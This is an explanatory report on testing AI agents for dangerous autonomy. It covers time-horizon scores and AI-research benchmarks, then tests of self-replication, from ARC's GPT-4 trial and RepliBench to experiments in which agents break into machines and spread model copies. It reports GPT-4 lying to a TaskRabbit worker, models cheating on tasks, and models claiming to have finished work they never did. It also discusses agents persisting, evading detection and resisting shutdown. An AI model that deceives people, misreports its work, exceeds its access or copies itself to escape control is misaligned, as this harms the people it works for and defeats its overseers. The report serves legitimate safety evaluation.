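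METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The two figures are about four and a half doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate in METR's January release. METR considered none of the estimates a reliable measure of the model's capabilities, but judged on other grounds that the model was not far above the existing state of the art. The rule for scoring cheating affected the estimate far more than the March correction or the change of suite, and adding longer tasks would not by itself have solved the problem.

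### Tests of AI research work

Several groups have tried to test agents on tasks closer to AI research itself. These tasks matter to the threat models because a system that can improve AI might speed up the development of its own successors. RE-Bench, an early attempt, sets seven machine-learning engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under the same kind of time limit. A program scores the results, for instance by measuring how well a trained model performs, so partial progress counts.

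Later suites have extended this design. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists MLE-Bench, PostTrainBench and MLS-Bench. In MLE-Bench, agents enter 75 past data-science competitions. In PostTrainBench, they give small language models further training, and in MLS-Bench, they devise improvements to existing machine-learning methods. These tests are objective and take few resources to repeat. But in all of them, someone has already chosen the question and decided how to measure success, which is often the hardest part of research.

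METR's "expenditure horizon" keeps the automatic score but replaces working time with money. It is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement, with the agent being better value on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

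Six models each started from a highly optimised record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR stresses that the estimate of human costs is very uncertain. The contest is also an unusual comparison because people had found many of the easier improvements before the agents began.

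MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses the shortage of long tasks more directly. Agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that current agents can complete versions of this task that would take people weeks. However, an agent can compare its program's behaviour with the original's as it works, so it gets constant, unambiguous feedback.

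In open-world evaluations, an agent works on an open-ended problem in realistic conditions, and experts judge its output and read its logs instead of relying on automatic scoring. Kapoor and colleagues discussed this type of test in a 2026 paper, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues later applied it to AI research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional credit for GPUs, and access to the open web. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would any submission.

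The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and did not fundamentally change course afterwards. When other AI systems pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, had nearly all the same faults.

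Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the results on judgment-heavy tasks in METR's November update were similar. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

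Results in other fields are more favourable to the agents. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take months. Much of this work was theoretical, and a computer can check some of the proofs step by step, so the contrast with Kirgis and colleagues' findings may partly reflect how easily each kind of result can be verified.

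Gusev and Bernal Neira also argue that a measured limitation is evidence about only one model on one date, while a measured capability does not go out of date in the same way. This is a good reason not to treat the two rejected papers as evidence of a lasting limit. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models.

### From long tasks to dangerous ones

The argument for treating the time horizon as a leading indicator is that different agentic threats require some of the same abilities. An agent has to keep track of its goal, use tools and recover from errors whether it is committing fraud, maintaining copies of itself or sabotaging its developer's experiments. A general measure of these abilities could give warning of threats that nobody has thought to test for individually.

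Some evidence suggests that the horizon tracks something general. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Replication results have also risen with horizons, from 6% for Claude Opus 4, which had a horizon of 101 minutes, to 81% for Opus 4.6.

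Time horizons in different fields differ much more in level than in trend. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software could have a horizon a hundred times shorter, about ten minutes, in another field. A rising software horizon is therefore a reason to expect dangerous abilities to improve too, but it doesn't show whether a particular ability has reached a dangerous level.

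The strongest evidence against easy transfer comes from AI companies' own work. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The curve above predicts that Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly a year older, would complete 57% of METR's three-hour tasks and 47% of its six-hour tasks. OpenAI's success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

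Naam focuses on the 80% success rate. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reach it on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear assignments and faulty tools, and that Google's reach it on tasks of about nine minutes. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

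Some of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows a project might finish in a tenth of the time that METR's contractors need. Even a full factor of ten would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam's choice of success rate also makes the companies' results look less impressive than they are. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures reaches 80% success at about 16 minutes but 50% at a little over two hours. OpenAI's two figures have also improved quickly, from only 23% and 13% in March. The company data show that METR's hours don't carry over directly to real work, but they don't show that agents' real abilities have stopped growing.

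An agent attempting something dangerous may face people trying to stop it, a difficulty that even messy office work lacks. Nobody in METR's timed tasks investigates suspicious activity or revokes the agent's access halfway through. When METR assessed the models that AI companies were using internally in early 2026, it found that agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries, all of which a rogue agent would need to stay ahead of defenders.

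The rejected research papers are also relevant to autonomous replication and adaptation, which requires an agent to abandon a failing plan. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this badly. They also managed their budgets poorly, which would be a serious weakness in an agent that had to pay for its own servers.

Time-horizon results probably transfer better to some steps of a threat than to others. Getting a model to run on a new machine gives quick feedback, since the copy either responds or doesn't, and agents have long horizons on this kind of work. Finding weaknesses in software is similar, and METR includes it among the work in which progress is easy to verify. An agent hiding from investigators, however, may not learn that it has made a mistake until it is too late to correct it.

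The two kinds of step also require different levels of reliability. Retries can make up for a low success rate when an agent has many targets, but they can't undo a detection. An agent with an independent 95% chance of avoiding detection on each of 20 tasks avoids it on all of them only 36% of the time. On METR's ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's fitted success rate has already fallen to 95% at a task length of about two minutes.

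For some threats, however, the time horizon may understate the danger. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. This is sensible for measuring how well an agent handles long, connected work. But a fraud campaign can consist of thousands of short, largely unrelated conversations, so an agent with a horizon of less than an hour could do a great deal of harm by running one.

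## Tests of the separate steps of replication

The time horizon is only indirect evidence about replication, because timed suites leave out many obstacles that a replicating agent would meet. Several groups have tested for replication more directly by dividing it into steps and scoring each one. Testing a single step is safer and cheaper than testing a full attempt, and when an agent fails, the testers know which step it failed.

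### ARC's trial of GPT-4

The best-known early trial took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) access to several early versions of the model. ARC ran the model in a simple loop that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself.

The program was to start on a cloud service with a small amount of money and an account with a language model API, a paid service that runs a model on the provider's computers. ARC wanted to know whether the program could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. An agent with such an account can replicate by copying only its scaffold, because each copy can call the same hosted model. This is much easier than moving the weights, but the provider can stop the copies by closing their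 accounts.

The tasks included installing an open-source language model on a new server, sending a deceptive message to a particular person, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. Another task was to make sensible plans, including identifying the main vulnerabilities in the model's own situation. Today that would count partly as a test of situational awareness. ARC preliminarily found the model "ineffective" at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

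The trial is mostly remembered for an exchange in which the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit login and explicitly suggested hiring a worker, though people often retell the story as if GPT-4 had thought of this. The model did make up the excuse, but the researchers gave it the way around the CAPTCHA, and finding ways around obstacles is a large part of what replication would require.

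ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could read longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to reach a reliable judgment.

### From twelve tasks to milestones

Later that year, Kinniment and colleagues filled part of this gap by testing four agents, built on versions of GPT-4 and Claude, on 12 tasks. The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 agent-task combinations and had a poor understanding of their own nature and situation. An agent completed three more tasks with the release version of GPT-4 than with an early version. OpenAI had not trained the model for replication in between, so general improvements were apparently enough to produce the gain.

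Partly for this reason, Kinniment and colleagues did not take lasting reassurance from the low scores. They warned that their tests could not rule out autonomous replication and adaptation in the next generation of models (roughly a hundredfold increase in effective training compute) unless developers also tested the models during training.

OpenAI's own tests a year later had a similar result. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials on replication tasks, such as loading an open-source model onto a cloud server, although it completed some of the substeps. If every trial had the same chance of success, 100 failures would rule out a success rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. But a score of zero doesn't show how far the agent got before it failed.

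Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind dealt with this problem in their 2024 set of "self-proliferation" tasks by dividing each of ten challenges into milestones, 45 in all, and testing the milestones individually as well as the whole challenge. The same suite contained self-reasoning tasks, which tested whether an agent could reason about its own set-up and modify it. The suite is an early example of testing replication and a form of situational awareness together.

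They also estimated how many bits of information an expert would have to supply for a model to complete every challenge. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, so an expert who picks the best of eight possible actions supplies three bits. *Gemma 2* (2024), DeepMind's report on an open model, includes results for three models.

| Model | Challenges passed end to end | Challenges with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert help needed |
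|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 bits |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 bits |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 bits |

Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone in two of the challenges but completed neither from start to finish. Two cases are limited evidence, but they show directly that a model can pass every step separately and still fail to put the steps together. An agent doing the whole task starts each step from the state it left after the previous one, including any mistakes it did not notice.

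Gemini 1.5 Pro passed over 50% more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but the last column shows that it needed only 15% less help. Most of the missing information must have belonged to steps that neither model could do, so the milestone counts make the newer model look closer to finishing than it was. Gemma 2 could not complete even the easiest challenge, installing a Bitcoin wallet.

### RepliBench

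The largest set of component tests is the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, which Black and colleagues at the British institute developed and published in 2025. They started from fault tree analysis, a method that engineers normally use to work out how a system could fail. They asked what an agent would need in order to replicate, then divided each requirement further until they had something they could test. This produced 20 task families with 86 individual tasks (the institute's announcement also gives the number as 65) in four domains:

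- **Obtaining weights:** copying a model's weights out of a controlled environment, with security measures of varying strength.
- **Obtaining resources:** acquiring money or computing power, for instance by opening a cloud account or persuading people to pay.
- **Replicating onto compute:** getting a working agent to run on new machines.
- **Persistence:** keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

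The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to real targets. Where possible, the institute replaced outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers with simulations. One of the most demanding task families, called recursive replication, required the agent to set up copies of itself across a network and then tested whether a copy could do the same. Checking only that a copy answers a question would miss faults that prevent it from copying itself.

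The institute tested seven models and charted the results of the best five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, did best. Its pass@10 score, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, was above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. It was above 50% on the hardest variant in nine families.

The models did well on tasks with well-defined interfaces. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent a machine of a suitable size and make cryptocurrency transactions. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a simulated Know Your Customer check, which financial companies use to verify a client's identity. They also had trouble with the more realistic protections on model weights and with setting up agents that keep running reliably.

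Some of the failures had causes other than a lack of ability. Some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, and others skipped subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and then refused to continue. Evaluators can distinguish these runs from failures of ability only by reading the transcripts.

### What pass@10 hides

A pass@10 of 50% requires a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt, by the formula for retries given earlier. Another measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k if each succeeds independently with probability p. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) suggests that when pass^k is far below pass@k, success depends heavily on chance exploration.

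| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten (pass@10) | Ten successes in ten (pass^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | nearly 0% |
| 6.7% | 50% | nearly 0% |
| 20% | 89% | nearly 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 35% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds at a step one time in five and an agent that almost never fails both score high on pass@10. The difference matters when an agent must complete several steps in a row. With a 6.7% chance of success on each of four independent steps, and one attempt at each, an agent would complete all four only about once in 50,000 runs.

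A score for a whole family of tasks is even harder to interpret. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how testers who make more than ten attempts can average over every possible group of ten. With exactly ten attempts there is only one such group, so an agent's pass@10 on a single task is either 0% or 100%. A family average of 50% might then mean that the agent solves half the tasks every time and the rest never, which is an average success rate of 50% per attempt. It might also mean that the agent has about a 7% chance of success on each attempt at every task. The average success rate can be anywhere between about 7% and 50%, and testers can't narrow it down from pass@10 alone.

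This gap between occasional and dependable success persists in newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each model attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% on all 20 attempts (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for average success, at 58%, but second for pass^20, at 47%. The tasks are office workflows, not replication tasks, so the results indicate only how large the gap can be.

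Pass@10 is still a sensible choice for some purposes. Evaluators looking for a dangerous ability want to know whether a model has it at all, and an agent that can see it has failed to rent a server can usually try again. Pass@10 suits persistence much less well, because retries can't undo a detection. Pass^k would be a better measure of whether an agent can survive a search or a shutdown attempt.

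### Two years of improvement

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later gave a trend for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. These are success rates, not pass@10 scores, so they are not directly comparable with the figure of 15 families out of 20. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the report to 18 December 2025.

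Models improved a great deal, but their strengths and weaknesses were much the same in the third quarter of 2025 as in the second. The five best were still good at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and still had difficulty getting onto new machines and staying there. The institute did not name the models in its charts. It warned that RepliBench tasks simplify what an agent would have to do in the real world, and that its testing may generally underestimate what models can do.

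These appear to be the latest public RepliBench results. They predate Claude Opus 4.6 and all later models, so they are a poor guide to which steps the best agents still fail. Scores had been rising quickly, so the steps that were difficult then are probably less difficult now.

### Engineering steps and replication steps

Much of RepliBench consists of ordinary computer work in an unusual setting, so a timed suite with enough tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity would cover a good part of it. The division below is approximate.

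| Domain | Largely ordinary engineering | More specific to replication |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Moving large files between servers | Getting them past a developer's protections |
| Obtaining resources | Using a cloud provider's website, making a payment | Passing identity checks, persuading people to pay |
| Replicating onto compute | Installing a model, writing an agent script | Making a copy that can make further copies |
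| Persistence | Building software to manage many machines from a specification | Keeping access while people try to end it |

The trend in software engineering scores supports this reading. The AI Security Institute found that the best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Replication scores rose over roughly the same period. This doesn't prove a common cause, but better general engineering should raise both. For the steps in the middle column, a separate replication test adds fairly little to what a developer could learn from a good timed suite.

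Separate tests are worthwhile for the steps in the right-hand column, which may not all improve together. Getting past protections on weights probably depends on cybersecurity skill, which timed suites measure. The AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Models did badly on the identity check partly because they could not make convincing images. The institute expected scores to rise substantially because image generation had improved since its tests, but a software time horizon would not predict that rise.

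Agents' failures to set up lasting deployments are harder to interpret. Some of the difficulty is long, fiddly engineering, which should become easier as agents' time horizons grow. The rest comes from facing an opponent, which a sandbox with fixed defences tests only weakly.

### What a pass or a failure establishes

The institute argues for component testing mainly on the basis of what can be inferred when models fail. If models can't do all of the tasks, it argues, they "likely can't autonomously replicate", at least under its model of what replication involves. A developer could use such failures as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

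Such an argument needs fairly thorough evidence of failure. An agent with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten attempts out of ten about one time in twenty, so ten straight failures rule out only rates above 26% at 95% confidence. Repeated attempts with the same model also don't show what further training could achieve. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* states that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" performance after training. ARC faced the same limitation in 2023, when it could not fine-tune GPT-4.

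A failed step also matters less if the agent can work around it. For example, an agent that can't pass an identity check might be able to pay with cryptocurrency instead. Failing to obtain its own weights is more serious for an agent that needs to run independently of its developer than for one that can rent access to the same model through an API. A count such as "15 of 20" treats all task families equally, so it is a reasonable way to track progress but doesn't reliably show how far a model is from replicating.

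Uuk and colleagues reviewed RepliBench in October 2026 and rated it "weakly implausible" on autonomous replication, meaning that it is evidence against the ability but has significant limitations. The other study they considered was weak evidence for the ability, and they rated the evidence overall as "speculative". Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025. The rating is defensible for those models, since none could do every component of replication. Applying it to the models of late 2026 would be a mistake, because the evidence against replication consisted of particular failures that later models may not share.

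Passing a component test shows only that an agent can carry out that step, at least occasionally, from the starting point the testers gave it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats recent studies of replication and related abilities as evidence about specific components, not about full loss of control. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to. As a small example of why, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone in two challenges without a complete run of either.

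If a model clearly fails several necessary steps, its developer can argue, without testing the whole process, that the model cannot replicate. Each new pass removes one of the failures that support this argument. When few are left, the developer needs either an end-to-end test or another reason to think the model is safe, such as good evidence that it would not try to replicate or that the developer's security would hold if it did.

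## Experiments in which agents copy themselves from start to finish

Several teams have published end-to-end replication tests since late 2024, with success rates from 0% to 90%. The rates are hard to compare because the teams gave their agents different things to copy, removed different obstacles beforehand and differed in which runs they counted.

### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

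A group at Fudan University in Shanghai published an early experiment in December 2024. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* describes how the researchers built agents on two open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download), one from Meta and one from Alibaba, and told them to replicate. In ten trials each, one agent produced a separate, working copy of itself five times and the other did so nine times.

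The group tested many more models for *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The paper's table lists 32, though the text gives thirty in one place. Each model ran in a general-purpose scaffold with a command line, and the researchers told it to replicate without explaining how. The target was a container (a software environment that behaves like a separate computer) that the agent could already access. The agent had to transfer the model's weights and its own scaffold there, install any missing software, and start both copies. A trial succeeded if the copied model and scaffold were running and answered queries.

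Eleven of the 32 systems made working copies of themselves. Success rates ranged from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Each model had only ten trials, so these rates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 40% for the smaller model and about 40% to 89% for the larger one. Size explains only part of the difference, since Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate from the same study for a model with 32 billion parameters.

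Pan and colleagues at Fudan contrast their results with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models had completed only a few replication steps. The companies' models ranked well above the ones the Fudan group tested on public leaderboards, so a lack of general ability can't explain the difference. Pan and colleagues note that the companies published few details of their scaffolds, and the Fudan group's better scaffolds may account for some of the difference.

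The Fudan task was also easier because the agents did not have to pay for a server, pass an identity check or get their weights past any protection. It was harder in one respect, because the copy needed the same functions as the original, whereas installing any open model was enough for some of the companies' tests. The Fudan results are good evidence that fairly small models could install themselves on a machine they were free to use, but don't contradict the companies' finding that models failed at other steps.

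Some researchers use "self-replication" for much simpler tasks. In *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of five tasks, an agent reaches the lowest replication level by duplicating its program in the same folder. The other tasks are to start a new process, leave one running in the background, schedule a program to restart, and copy the agent's program to a neighbouring container. The benchmark's scales for replication and persistence both go up to level 5, but none of the tasks goes above level 2.

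Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted all five tasks and succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts (65%). None of the tasks requires an agent to move a model's weights, and two accept a harmless program in place of the agent. A model could therefore pass the whole suite without producing a second model that runs independently.

SOCK's overall score is a poor guide even to performance on these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five but had the lowest score, 7.58 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for the highest, 52.76. The score also rewards speed, economy and going unnoticed, and gives partial credit for failed tasks. It is the geometric mean of the five results, so a few low values reduce it sharply. For example, task scores of 50, 50, 50, 0.5 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of about 30 but a geometric mean of about 8.

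### Adding a break-in

In 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, ran experiments in which the agent had no login for the target machine. They used a single prompt to instruct the agent to break into a web application, take control of the machine that hosted it, and install a model and scaffold there. A run succeeded if the installed model answered queries. The researchers built four target applications, each with one easily exploited weakness and no further defences. They ran more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt.

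They also recorded how far each run got. These are the results for three generations of Claude, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (36 runs) | Opus 4.5 (37 runs) | Opus 4.6 (36 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Weights on the target | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Model software started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answers queries | 6% | 16% | 81% |

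Even the oldest of these models gained control of the target every time, so almost all the differences among them came from the installation. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights, while Opus 4.5 failed most often at the last step. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 at that step alone, its success rate would have been about 60% instead of 16%. For the Claude models, the experiment mostly tested whether an agent could install a large model on an unfamiliar machine, which is ordinary systems engineering.

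Breaking in was a bigger obstacle for some open-weight models. Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, gained full control in 58% of the runs it did not refuse and produced a working copy in 33%.

### Claude and GPT installed Qwen

The Claude and GPT models in the experiment ran on their developers' servers, so agents using them through an API could not access the models' weights. Air and colleagues therefore put the weights of another model, Qwen3.5-122B, on the attacking machine for these agents to install. No Claude or GPT model copied itself, and the 81% for Opus 4.6 is how often it set up a working copy of Qwen.

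A copy that Opus 4.6 installs has only Qwen's abilities, which limits what it could do next. Qwen3.5-122B completed the same task in 19% of the runs it did not refuse. If both rates held for a second target, Opus 4.6 would install a copy that then made a further copy in about 15% of cases (0.81 × 0.19). An agent that copied itself could keep its abilities from one generation to the next.

The open-weight models copied their own weights. Qwen3.5-35B never succeeded in 25 runs without refusals, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 4 of 31. Qwen3.6-27B had a 33% success rate, the same as GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, and Air and colleagues describe the small model as matching GPT-5.4. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because Qwen3.6-27B could start a second agent to handle the installation, whereas GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session and install a model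 more than four times as large.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They saved machines on which an agent had installed Qwen3.5-122B and used them as starting points for attacks on new targets. The copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at the second step and 6 of 94 at the third, again excluding refusals. Multiplying the rates for all three steps gives about one complete chain in 930 attempts, with one try per step. The fall from 19% to 9% to 6% is not good evidence that copies deteriorate, because the later targets had different weaknesses.

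In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new attack. They also ran one chain without this help, using Qwen3.6-27B. After a single prompt, the agent spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each copy launched the next, and the researchers stopped the experiment after the third. This shows an unaided chain is possible against weak targets, but one run is little evidence of how often it would work.

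### Which runs count

The success rates that Air and colleagues emphasise exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 12, which is 33% of the 36 remaining runs but only 15% of all 82. Excluding refusals doesn't change the rate for Opus 4, which never refused, but makes it much higher for some other models.

| Model | Successes | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
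|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% of 36 | 6% of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% of 37 | 14% of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% of 36 | 72.5% of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% of 47 | 0% of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0% of 85 | 0% of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring capability, particularly with open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing. The rate over all runs is more relevant to what happens when someone gives such a prompt to a hosted model whose refusals still work.

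Neither rate measures GPT-5.4's ability exactly. Its true success rate on this task would be 15% if it would have failed in every run it refused, and 71% if it would have succeeded in all of them. The 33% figure assumes that the refused runs would have gone about as well as the others. This may be wrong, because the wording of the prompt affected how often models refused and could also have affected how well they worked.

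### Replication and the time horizon

METR has measured time horizons for four of the models that Palisade tested, which allows a rough comparison between general autonomy and replication. The intervals in the last column are at the 95% confidence level for the replication rate, which excludes refusals.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Successful replications | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 minutes | 2 of 36 | 2% to 18% |
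| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 0 of 47 | 0% to 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 6 of 37 | 8% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 29 of 36 | 65% to 90% |

The horizon for Opus 4.6 reflects METR's March 2026 correction, but the other three predate it and may be up to 20% too high. This makes little difference to the overall pattern, in which the model with by far the longest horizon was also by far the best at replication. Given the intervals, luck is a poor explanation for its lead.

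Four models are too few to establish how closely the two abilities are related. The two rankings differ only in the order of GPT-5 and Opus 4, but random rankings of four models would agree at least this well one time in six. Three of the four are also successive versions of Claude, so anything that improved steadily at Anthropic over those nine months would show a similar relationship with replication.

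GPT-5 is the only evidence here on whether the relationship holds across companies, and it doesn't fit well. Its horizon was twice that of Opus 4, yet it never succeeded, while Opus 4 succeeded twice. That difference could easily be chance. But GPT-5.1 also failed in all 85 runs it did not refuse, which suggests that OpenAI's 2025 models had a specific weakness on this task.

The horizon is also a poor guide to how suddenly replication improves. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon slightly more than doubled while the replication rate rose fivefold, largely because the newer model could complete the final step. Palisade also did not time a skilled person on its task, so nobody can use METR's fitted curves to predict the success rates.

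### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's targets needed powerful GPUs, which most machines lack. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments with much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Zhou and Freeman consider whether a small model could spread across internet-connected consumer devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They predict that a population of copies would double only every few days but would be difficult to shut down.

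One experiment tested whether TV boxes could run an AI model. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese article on the study, the researchers bought 15 boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, at $55 apiece. They split Gemma4-26B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across the boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second. The researchers installed the model themselves, so the result shows what the devices can run but not whether an agent could copy itself onto them.

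At that speed, the model would produce about 34,000 tokens a day. If making a copy took 100,000 tokens, each copy would take about three days, which is consistent with the researchers' estimate of slow growth. The article also considers a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) the size of Kimwolf, which infected more than two million machines at its peak. In groups of 15, these machines could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article estimates their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, roughly that of 40 H100 GPUs, but multiplying the measured speed by the number of copies gives only about 52,000. By either figure, a botnet of that size would have far less computing power than a single large data centre.

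In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, tried by itself to install a different small model, Llama3.1-8B, on nine types of hardware and got it running on eight. Conventional malware usually needs a person to prepare it for each new type of device, so an AI system would have its clearest advantage in adapting to new hardware.

Agents also did better when they could read notes from earlier attempts. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation of notes. A population of agents could therefore pass on improvements without retraining any model, which makes the adaptation part of autonomous replication and adaptation easier. Notes on one kind of device may be of little use on another, so it is uncertain how far this would go.

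The end-to-end test required the agent to find the eight machines on an isolated network, get access to them, install a model and continue spreading. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that it was the only open-weight model in the study to complete this test.

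As in Palisade's experiments with Claude and GPT, the agent, GLM-5.2, did not install itself. It spread a separate model with 8 billion parameters, so the test does not show that a model of that size could have done the same work. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps. The experiments with the TV boxes and the network of eight machines were separate. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that Anthropic has not demonstrated autonomous spread across real household devices.

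Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Small models that carry their own weights from device to device might appear soon afterwards.

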